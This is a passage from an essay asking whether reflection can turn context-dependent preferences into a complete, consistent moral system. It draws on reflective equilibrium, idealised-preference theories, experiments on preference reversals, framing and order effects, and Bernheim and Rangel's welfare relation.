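# Can reflection turn context-dependent preferences into a complete and consistent moral system?

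## Preferences, contexts and what it means for a moral system to be total

A preference is a comparative evaluation in which a person rates one thing above another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people choose. Some moral philosophers go further and hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, or what she would prefer if she knew the facts and had thought the matter over.

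People's preferences, however, often depend on the occasion. The wording of a question, the order of the options or a passing mood can reverse a preference, so preferences from different occasions can contradict one another. On some questions a person has no preference on any occasion. Moral judgements vary in much the same way. Philosophers who base moral theories on preferences or judgements usually answer that reflection will correct mistakes and settle conflicts. Reflection might produce one consistent moral system with a verdict for every situation, but it might also stop before settling every conflict, lead the same person to different conclusions, or leave many questions open.

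### Preference relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the standard notation. A ≽ B means that a person finds A at least as good as B. If she also finds B at least as good as A, she is indifferent between them (A ∼ B). If she does not, she strictly prefers A (A ≻ B). A preference relation is the full set of such comparisons over a fixed collection of options, its domain. Two properties matter most:

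- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Completeness*: for any A and B in the domain, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.

A relation with both properties is a complete ranking, a list from best to worst that may include ties. A gap is a pair of options for which neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, so the person has no comparison between them. In a tie, both hold, as when someone finds two hotels equally good.

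Real preferences are often neither transitive nor complete. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may rate every neighbouring pair a tie and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last, which breaks transitivity. Incompleteness is even more common, and often harmless. A person who prefers one of five objects to all the others doesn't need to rank the remaining four.

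The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity by comparing preference to length. If "longer than" could be circular, it would be hard to say what anyone was measuring. A second argument is that a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gets no guidance in choosing among the three, because whichever she picks, she prefers another. (A trader could also charge her for every swap round the circle, which is known as the money pump.) Critics answer that people have real preferences between lottery outcomes, which nobody can choose between, so there must be more to a preference than guidance. That seems right about preferences in general, but circular preferences are still a serious defect in a moral system, because people want one largely for guidance.

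### Three contexts and one circle

A context is the circumstances of a choice or judgement, apart from the options themselves, such as the wording, the order, the person's mood and what else is on offer. Suppose Ines is looking for somewhere to live. Flat A is two streets from her office, flat B has a garden on the edge of town, and flat C is round the corner from her parents. She makes three comparisons, learning nothing new about the flats between them. On a wet Monday, after waiting forty minutes for a train, she compares A with B and prefers A. On a sunny Sunday she compares B with C and prefers B. After a long phone call with her mother she compares C with A and prefers C.

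With the context marked as a subscript, Ines's preferences among the flats are A ≻₁ B, B ≻₂ C and C ≻₃ A. These are consistent, because each applies only in its own context. They become inconsistent if Ines drops the subscripts and asks which flat she prefers regardless of context. A ≻ B and B ≻ C together require A ≻ C, but she also has C ≻ A. A single ranking can include any two of her preferences, but not all three.

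To get a ranking, Ines has to give up at least one of her three preferences, and giving up any one is enough. Without the preference from the telephone call, the ranking is A, B, C. Without Monday's, it is B, C, A, and without Sunday's, it is C, A, B. Each ranking puts a different flat at the top, and the three preferences alone give her no reason to choose one ranking over another. She has to find that reason somewhere else, perhaps in a reason to trust one of the occasions more than the others.

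Preferences can also form a circle while the context stays fixed, so a circle alone doesn't prove that context caused it. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from George Schumm, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. In each comparison, the two boxes seem tied to her on the other two colours.

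Suppose Ines can also choose a houseboat, D. She has never lived on water, and she never prefers the boat to any of the flats, prefers any of the flats to the boat, or rates them equal. This leaves three gaps in her preferences, one for each flat. The gaps remain however she repairs the circle, because a ranking of the flats does not limit where the boat should go.

### Complete rankings and total systems

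A complete ranking and a total moral system are easy to confuse, but neither guarantees the other. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of items in its domain, whereas a total moral system specifies what a person may do in every situation that could arise.

Even if Ines had a complete ranking of all four homes, she could not tell from it whether she may lie about her income to get the top one. Ranking every possible outcome would not determine which acts are permissible either. Many people think it is permissible to do somewhat less good than one could, or wrong to bring about the best outcome by killing someone. A person needs a further rule to get from "this outcome is better" to "you may do this".

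Conversely, a moral system can easily be total without a complete or consistent ranking of outcomes. The rule "never break a promise, and otherwise do as you like" gives a verdict on every act but ranks no outcomes. Another rule permits an option as long as no available option is better. If Ines has to choose between flat A and the houseboat, neither is better, so the rule permits both, and the gap in her ranking causes no problem. If she has to choose among A, B and C while her preferences still form a circle, each flat is worse than another, so the rule forbids all three. That is a verdict of a kind, but she can't follow it if she has to take one of the flats.

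Totality is worth having, then, only in a system that also respects what people believe about right and wrong. Ngo (2019), in *Arguments for moral indefinability*, builds this into his definitions. He treats an ethical theory as a procedure that endorses a moral claim, rejects it or does neither. A theory is incomplete if it neither endorses nor rejects either a claim or its negation, even though we think the choice between them is morally important. Anyone can remove a contradiction by adding exceptions, he points out, for instance by applying one set of principles when fewer than a certain number of lives are at stake and another set above that number, but this creates a boundary that nobody can defend.

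The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* suggests that a moral system faithful to the complexity of moral life would probably not be total, because it would contain elements that can conflict, and rules of priority among them are unlikely to cover every contingency. Utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, is more unified but reflects less of that complexity. People still cannot generally deduce what to do from it, because they would need far too much information. But if welfare is well defined, utilitarianism has a verdict for each case, even when ignorance prevents anyone from working it out.

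### Gaps and ignorance

The same distinction applies to preferences. When Ines has nothing to say about the houseboat, she may have a preference she has not discovered, or she may have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides incompleteness into three kinds, according to how a person could resolve it.

Incompleteness is *uniquely resolvable* when it has exactly one resolution. Ines spends some time on a boat, finds the damp unbearable, and realises that anyone who knew her well could have predicted it. Her preference was complete all along, and she lacked only knowledge or reflection.

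Incompleteness is *multiply resolvable* when there are several ways to resolve it. If Ines tries the boat in June, she comes to prefer it to every flat, but if she tries it in November, she comes to prefer every flat to it. Suppose that either preference would last, even after she learned about the other season. Then nothing about her at the start settles which one correctly extends what she already valued.

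Some incompleteness is *irresolvable*, usually because the options differ in advantages that the person cannot weigh against each other. The encyclopedia's examples include a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

These are hard for a person to tell apart, since all of them feel like not knowing what one prefers. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who could not decide whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave for England and join the Free French. Sartre thought the case showed that reasoning could not answer such a question. An optimist about reflection would say that the student had not finished thinking, and the story is consistent with both readings.

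Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, describes values as contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. A person's values are *contradictory* when she has firm opinions that conflict, such as a love of food and a wish to be thin. They are *underdefined* when she has no strong opinion and her answer depends heavily on the phrasing, such as whether a question mentions the people saved or the people who die. They are *changeable* because they shift with social pressure, new roles in life and new information, often without her noticing. They are *manipulable* because capable humans, and potentially advanced AI, can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a particular direction. Armstrong draws no sharp line between the first two, because underdefined values become contradictory as the conflicting opinions grow firmer. Ines's circle could be either,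 depending on how strongly she feels on each occasion. Her silence about the boat is plainly underdefinition, and an estate agent who shows her the garden flat only on sunny Sundays is manipulating her.

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that much of this apparent mess is only a failure to foresee consequences, and that someone who could live in each alternative for a while would end up with far steadier preferences. If so, most gaps are uniquely resolvable and more experience would close them. But as the June and November visits show, this argument has to assume that the order and manner of the experience don't affect which preferences the person ends up with.

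### Reflective equilibrium

One influential account of reflection begins with Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1955 that people justify rules of inference by their fit with the inferences they accept, and justify particular inferences by their fit with the rules. John Rawls had proposed a related procedure for ethics in 1951, based on the considered judgements of competent judges, and he named the method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts from her considered judgements, which are the moral judgements she makes confidently when she is reasonably well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. She looks for general principles that would account for them. If a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and she is in equilibrium when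 they agree.

Considering only considered judgements already removes some of the influence of context. Ines could similarly discount Monday's preference because she formed it in a temper, and so arrive at the ranking B, C, A. But her temper may not have distorted that preference, since a person on a cold platform may have the most accurate idea of what commuting is like.

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she fits principles to her initial judgements and smooths out irregularities. As *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* notes, the principles also extend her judgements beyond the areas where she was confident at first, so they might fill gaps. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, the version Rawls endorsed, she considers every principle that her judgements might plausibly fit, along with the arguments for and against each, and may revise any judgement. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully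 reach this state. When a principle applies to a case she had not judged before, she makes a new judgement, which may agree or disagree with the principle. Whether the gap can be filled in one way or several depends on whether her existing values determine that judgement.

### Idealised preference

The other approach defines a person's good by what she would want if she were improved in specified ways, such as having more information or thinking more clearly. A specification of these improvements is called an idealisation procedure. The motive for idealising is that getting what one actually wants can go badly. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. On a full-information account, her good depends on what she would prefer if she knew what each life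 open to her would be like.

Railton worked out a version of this in detail in a 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). For a person A, he imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's constitution and circumstances, and no defect in reasoning about means to ends. A+ considers what he would want his ordinary self to want if he were to find himself in A's position, rather than what he wants for himself. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton takes the views of A+ to generate a ranking of what is better and worse for A. Philosophers still dispute the account. *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) is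 one challenge.

Related theories differ in what they define and in whose responses count. In 1952, Roderick Firth defined right action by the reactions of an ideal observer. In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, identifies values with whatever people would tend to value under ideal conditions for valuing. Michael Smith takes a more demanding view in his contribution to the symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, arguing that people seeking reasons to support a moral belief are looking for ones that would convince any rational creature.

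Reflective equilibrium and idealised preference both need reflection to reach an end point, but failing to reach one would create a different problem for each. Reflective equilibrium is primarily a way of justifying beliefs. A person who never reaches it lacks that justification, though there may still be moral truths that she has missed. Rawls accepted that a person might be able to reach more than one equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reached. Defenders can accept this by saying that two equilibria may be equally justified.

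Theories of idealised preference have fewer ways to explain gaps and conflicts in preference. Sobel describes the subjectivist as claiming that the right sort of desire grounds what is good for a person, rather than merely tracking it. If the improved Ines has no preference between the garden flat and the houseboat, and does not rate them equal either, then on such a theory neither is better for her and they are not equally good. If one way of informing her leads her to prefer the boat and another leads her to prefer the flat, the theorist has to say which way counts. The theorist cannot appeal to an independent fact about what is good for her, because the procedure was meant to determine what is good for her.

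Disagreement between people is a bigger problem for some of these theories than for others. Railton expects different things to be good for different individuals, and he leaves open how determinate moral judgements are. Smith's theory would face a much deeper problem if rational creatures could not convince one another. He allows that a theory like his might lead to an error theory, which holds that people's moral concepts are in order but none of their moral judgements is true.

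## Coffee mugs, gambles and trolley problems: choices that change with the context

Ines's circle is invented, but psychologists and economists have been producing similar conflicts in experiments for more than fifty years. They usually keep the options the same and change some feature of the situation that seems irrelevant. People's answers change too, both about cheap goods and about questions of life and death. Researchers disagree about whether people had a settled preference all along, and some philosophers doubt that the answers really conflict.

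### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) constructed pairs of bets with nearly equal average value. Each pair had a safe bet, such as a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1 (an average of $3.95), and a long shot, such as a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2 (an average of $3.94).

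In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. Nobody actually played or sold a bet. A student who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet from a pair.

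These students weren't close to indifferent. They had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the ratings were as high for choices they later contradicted (3.10 on average) as for choices they stuck to (3.06). Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals either. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5 percent of cases, and chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher in only 3.1 percent. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random slips would make the two kinds of reversal equally common.

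Their explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for everything else, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). The sizes of the possible losses strongly predicted their choices (0.82) but not their prices.

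In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Each made every decision three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the third time. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of their interview with one student who chose the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

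The interviewer tried to persuade the eleven reversers to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after seeing how a money pump could take their points. The other two refused to change any and insisted that all their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

Economists suspected that the effect came from poor experimental technique. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to discredit it as a finding about economic behaviour by removing flaws, such as weak incentives, that might have produced it. The reversals survived, as Collins and James (2015) note. Real money even seemed to make them more frequent, although later economists have questioned the measure behind that conclusion. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also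 found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who presumably had plenty of practice evaluating bets.

### The price of a mug

Context also changes how much people value ordinary objects, which, unlike gambles, take no arithmetic to evaluate. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a range of prices up to $9.25. Buyers said whether they would buy a mug at each price. Choosers said whether they would rather have a mug or each sum of money. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87.

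The most important comparison here is between sellers and choosers. Both groups decide between a mug and a sum of money, and neither has to pay for anything. If the sum is $5, the typical seller keeps the mug, while the typical chooser takes the money. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students and left the price tags on the mugs, sellers again wanted twice as much money as choosers to go without a mug ($7.00 against $3.50).

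No student named both prices, so the experiment doesn't directly show anyone contradicting themselves. But the students were assigned to groups at random, so the groups would otherwise have valued the mugs about equally. Many sellers must have named a higher price than they would have as choosers.

People often bargain by asking high and offering low, and some might have done so here out of habit. To test this, Kahneman and colleagues first had 44 students at Cornell University trade tokens that each student could exchange for a stated amount of cash. If ownership makes no difference to value, about half of all randomly distributed objects should change hands. Trade in tokens matched that prediction, so the students could evidently trade sensibly when they knew what a thing was worth to them. When the same students then traded mugs under the same rules, only a fifth of the predicted trades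 took place.

The experimenters attribute the gap between the two prices to *loss aversion*, the tendency to give more weight to losing something than to gaining the same thing. A seller thinks of the mug as something to lose. They consider this a real effect of ownership on preference rather than a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reply that being handed a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, though this does not show which of the two prices is wrong.

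### Snacks chosen a week ahead

The mug experiment compared different people facing identical options, whereas Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, went back to the same people a week later. They offered 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week's time. The employees chose between fruit and less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most were hungry. Delivery was also set for one of these two times, which made four groups of 50 people.

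| | Delivery after lunch | Delivery in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Chose after lunch | 13 of 50 chose an unhealthy snack | 27 of 50 |
| Chose in the late afternoon | 22 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

People chose more unhealthy snacks for a late-afternoon delivery, which makes sense if they expected to be hungry then. But for the same delivery time, they also chose more unhealthy snacks if they were hungry when choosing, even though hunger now has no effect on how much someone will enjoy a snack days later.

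When the researchers came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. In each group, between 62 and 82 percent of those who had picked fruit now took something unhealthy, while no more than 8 percent moved the other way. Hunger can't explain all of this, because some people switched even though they were equally hungry on both days.

Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch with a model in which a person counts whatever happens now in full and multiplies everything later by 0.5. Suppose fruit is worth 25 on the day she eats it and 200 the next day, because of its effects on health, while chocolate is worth 100 on each day. If she eats immediately, fruit scores 25 + (0.5 × 200) = 125 and chocolate scores 100 + (0.5 × 100) = 150, so she takes the chocolate. If she orders in advance, both days are in the future, so fruit scores 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and chocolate scores 0.5 × 200 = 100,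 and she orders fruit. Her preference reverses even though her values for the snacks and her rule for combining them stay the same. More information about the snacks would not help her, since she already knows what each is worth.

### Six hundred lives

Context also changes people's choices when lives are at stake, which matters more to ethics than inconsistency about mugs and chocolate. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Of the 152 students in one group, 72 percent preferred a programme that would save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people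 would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group preferred the first.

Philosophers who rely on intuitions about imaginary cases responded to findings of this kind by arguing that most of the evidence came from people with no training in philosophy, and that trained philosophers might do better. A guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, calls this argument the expertise defence.

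Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by giving moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups by similar amounts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report a larger follow-up experiment in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

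Everyone first judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person instead. In Push, someone stops it by pushing a hiker into its path. Some people saw a variant called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. People rated Switch 3.2 on average when they read it first and 4.2 when they had just read one of the other cases, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Twenty-four percent rated Push and Switch equally bad when Switch came first, and 45 percent did when it came second.

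Participants then saw versions of the disease problem. Of the philosophers who read about deaths first, 79 percent chose the gamble, compared with 32 percent of those who read about lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Philosophers were no less sensitive than other academics to order or wording, and the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small difference.

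Half of the participants also received instructions to reflect before answering. They had to wait at least fifteen seconds and think about arguments for and against the action and about how they would respond if the case were described differently. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 for the others. The instructions made them less likely to rate the two boxcar cases equally bad (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the others), but order and wording affected them just as much.

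Rawls had in mind far more reflection than a minute and a half with an online questionnaire. The results are more worrying for philosophers who said that they already had a stable opinion about the boxcar cases, or that they were experts on them. Their opinions look much more like considered judgements, yet the order of the cases affected them at least as much as it affected their colleagues. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases equally bad when Switch came first, compared with 56 percent when it came second. These groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of expertise, but there was no sign of a large one.

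The evidence about general principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46 percent after seeing them in the other. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Such an order effect would be serious for reflective equilibrium, because people are supposed to use principles to correct their judgements about cases. But the 2015 experiment did not reproduce it, with 59 percent accepting the doctrine in one order and 62 percent in the other. Philosophers' views on another principle did depend on which cases they had seen. After Drop, 32 percent said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming someone at a distance, compared with 22 percent after Push.

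### How many people change their answer

Figures like 72 and 22 percent compare groups, so they don't show how many individuals would answer differently if the wording changed. If every change went in the same direction, 50 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's students would have answered differently with the other wording. If some changes went the opposite way and cancelled others out, the share could be as high as 94 percent. For the judgement that Push and Switch are equally bad, the same calculation gives a range of 21 to 69 percent.

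For this reason, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have argued that comparisons between groups are not enough to determine how unreliable moral judgements are, and that researchers also need to give the same person both versions. In 2016, Joanna Demaree-Cotton drew a more optimistic conclusion from the published experiments. She argued that a judgement is unreliable only if the wording is likely to determine it, and that this isn't very likely for most moral judgements in these experiments. The lower limit of 21 percent fits her view, since it would mean that nearly four in five people give the same answer in either order. The disease problem doesn't fit it well, because at least half of the answers depend on the wording.

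The disease problem is also an unusually strong case. In 2021, McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on how positive and negative wording affects moral judgement, and found an average effect of half a standard deviation. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the effect fell to 0.22 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about 59 percent of the people who read one version would score above the median of those who read the other, compared with 50 percent if wording had no effect. So a change of wording usually leaves most moral judgements roughly the same.

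Order effects have limits too. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that only judgements of normally acceptable actions shift, and only when people have just considered an unacceptable one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are mostly consistent with this. Ratings of Switch moved by a full point, whereas ratings of Push moved by only 0.3, from 5.5 to 5.2. Because Push ratings still shifted, the claim that "only" acceptable actions are affected is a little too strong.

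A person with mostly stable judgements can still be inconsistent, since just three of Ines's preferences formed a circle. But the averages suggest that she would have plenty of firm judgements to start from when she tried to resolve it.

### Constructed or discovered

Paul Slovic explains these results by proposing that people often have no preference until somebody asks for one. They then construct it on the spot, and the question affects what they construct. If he is right, the student who priced the long shot at 550 points but chose the safe bet had no single underlying ranking of the two to misreport. Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to make the reversals go away, later proposed that people do have stable underlying preferences but have to discover them. In his view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar situation are unreliable, but they improve with practice, feedback and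 a reason to care about the result.

On Plott's view, many apparent gaps and conflicts in people's preferences can be resolved in only one way. If Slovic is right, though, more experience might create a preference rather than reveal one that already existed.

Some market experiments support Plott. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affect reversals in and outside markets. According to Collins and James, reversals became less frequent in these experiments. In other experiments with repeated auctions, the amounts of money involved in the reversals shrank. In some experiments, the reversals that remained after repetition and feedback went about equally in both directions, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's calculation predicts for random slips.

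The mug experiment supports Slovic's view. Students at Cornell took part in four markets for mugs, any of which might be the one that counted, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices did not close. Kahneman and colleagues also reexamined earlier studies that seemed to show experience closing the gap. In one of them, sellers' average price was 77 times buyers' in an initial hypothetical survey, 6.1 times in the first auction where people might really have to trade, and 5.6 times in the last. Nearly all of the narrowing therefore came before anyone had practised trading for real.

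Even when practice makes people consistent, it may not reveal preferences they already had. Participants in a repeated market usually hear the going price after each round, and they may start to copy it. To support Plott, an experiment would have to show people arriving at the same values from different starting points. The disease problem offers a rough test, because each participant in the 2015 experiment saw one version about deaths and one about lives saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that answers to the second version moved towards the answers people typically gave to the first. The participants may have been trying to be consistent, but their answers still depended on which version they saw first.

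I would expect Plott to be right about groceries and Slovic to be right about trolleys.

A shopper who buys the wrong coffee finds out at breakfast and can buy a different one next week. Someone who misjudges the boxcar case gets no comparable feedback, however many times she considers it. The philosophers in these experiments had years of practice but no such feedback, so their results don't refute Plott's hypothesis, but they make it hard to rely on in ethics, where most practice also lacks feedback.

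### Whether the context is part of the outcome

These experiments show inconsistency only if people faced the same options in both contexts. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in which the options clearly differ. A guest is offered a fruit bowl with one apple left in it and politely takes nothing, though she would have taken an apple if there had been two. Taking the last apple is rude because it leaves none for anyone else, so she sees it as a different outcome from taking one of two. Her ranking is consistent: an apple with one left over, then no apple, then the last apple.

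The philosopher John Broome discussed a harder example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. He can escape the circle by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

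But if this move is always available, nobody can ever be inconsistent. Ines could say that flat A on a wet Monday is a different outcome from flat A after a call from her mother, and do the same for the other flats. She then has six outcomes instead of three, and her preferences are A₁ ≻ B₁, B₂ ≻ C₂ and C₃ ≻ A₃. No outcome appears in more than one of these, so they can't form a circle. But six outcomes make fifteen pairs, and she has compared only three of them. The other twelve comparisons are missing, and she still doesn't know which flat to rent.

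Nissan-Rozen (2011), in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, starts from the demands that people's moral judgements meet the ordinary standards of consistency and that a moral theory stay close enough to a person's own judgements for her to be willing to act on it. These demands can conflict when her judgements are cyclic, as when she ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. If she could redescribe the options without limit, the demands would never conflict, but only because the demand for consistency would no longer rule anything out.

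Broome's solution was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise a person has to be indifferent between them. The guest's outcomes count as different, since rudeness is a good reason not to take an apple. But Ines's don't if the weather on the day she compared the flats is no reason to prefer living in one. She must then be indifferent between A₁ and A₃, between B₁ and B₂, and between C₂ and C₃, so her preferences are circular again: A₁ ≻ B₁ ∼ B₂ ≻ C₂ ∼ C₃ ≻ A₃ ∼ A₁.

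The snack experiment contains both kinds of difference. Being hungry when the snack arrives changes what it is like to eat it, so a person can reasonably want chocolate at five o'clock and an apple after lunch. But if she orders the snack a week ahead, her hunger at the time of ordering doesn't affect the snack or what it will be like to eat. The mug case is less clear. People can have good reasons to keep something they would never have bought, such as a grandmother's teapot, but the sellers had only just been given their mugs.

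The psychologist David Mandel has defended people's answers to the disease problem in a similar way. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whether people see a version first or second, and it did not. They add that experts on the problem should know the numbers are meant to be exact. They accept that some other interpretation might still make the answers rational.

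Redescription is least convincing for the boxcar cases. The person on the side-track dies in the same way, and for the same reason, whichever story the reader saw first. A defender could say that reading Push first draws attention to something that also matters in Switch, such as what it is like to be the one who dies. But philosophers who had known both cases for years should already have noticed this.

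Broome's rule therefore keeps consistency from becoming empty, but it can't be used to test someone's preferences until one has decided which differences between outcomes are good reasons for a preference. Ines must make that decision before she can test for consistency, so the test can't settle it for her.

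## A cafeteria line: recovering one preference from many contexts

When a person's choices change with the context, anyone who wants to give her what she prefers has to decide which choices to go by. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) illustrates the problem with a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put the food in some order. She could pick the order she thinks would make customers best off, pick one at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own.

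Opponents of paternalism would favour giving customers what they would choose on their own. But what they would choose depends on the order of the food, which is what the cafeteria's director is trying to decide. Suppose a customer, Joe, takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. Whichever she puts in front, she can say that she is giving him what he chooses. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that in such cases the customers' true "preferences" do not formally exist, and that the director should aim at their welfare instead. Employers face the same problem with more at stake. Far more workers join a pension plan if their employer enrols them automatically than if they have to sign up, although they are free to join or stay out either way.

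Economists have tried two ways of finding a preference behind choices like Joe's. Some keep only the comparisons that are the same in every context. Others try to identify his mistakes and work out what he would choose without them.

### What every context agrees on

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rely on agreement. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the context. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose in that situation. They then define a relation P*:

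x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) where x and y are both in X, y is not in C(X, d).

x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y, in any context, when x is available. The definition covers choices from large sets as well as pairs. If Joe once takes fruit from a counter of ten dishes, including cake, then cake isn't unambiguously chosen over fruit.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating options from contexts by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A planner who has to give Joe a red or a green car can ask which he would choose, because colour means the same whoever chooses. Colour therefore belongs to the option. But if the options were "cake that Joe chooses at noon" and "fruit that Joe chooses at noon", the planner could provide neither, since anything she hands him is something she chose. The time of choosing therefore belongs to the context.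 Unlike Broome's rule, this test doesn't require deciding which preferences are rational. Bernheim and Rangel accept that some features are hard to classify, but their definition works however those features are classified.

P* cannot contain a cycle if the person always chooses something from the options she is offered. Suppose there were a cycle, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on up to xₙ P* x₁. If she is offered exactly these n options, in any context, she doesn't choose x₂, because x₁ is available. She doesn't choose x₃, because x₂ is available, and the same reasoning rules out every option up to xₙ. She doesn't choose x₁ either, because xₙ is available. So she chooses nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something.

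The proof depends on what Ines would choose if she were offered all the options together. She has compared her flats only in pairs, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. If those were the only choices she could ever face, P* would contain the same cycle. But suppose she has to pick from all three flats at once and takes A. She has now chosen A when C was available, so P* no longer ranks C above A. It still ranks A above B and B above C, but it doesn't rank A against C. (Bernheim and Rangel use an example with this structure to show that P* need not be transitive.) If her choice from the three flats also varied, so that she took A on the wet Monday, B on the sunny Sunday and C after the phone call, P* would not rank any flat above another.

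### The price of agreement

In the mug experiment, the median chooser valued a mug at $3.12 and the median owner at $7.12. The choosers and owners were different people, but imagine one man, Omar, who would give either figure depending on whether he had just been handed the mug.

| Sum on offer | Omar as a chooser | Omar as an owner | Unambiguous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | takes the mug | keeps the mug | mug over $2 |
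| $5 | takes the money | keeps the mug | none |
| $8 | takes the money | takes the money | $8 over mug |

The mug ranks above every sum below $3.12, and every sum above $7.12 ranks above the mug. Everything in between is a gap.

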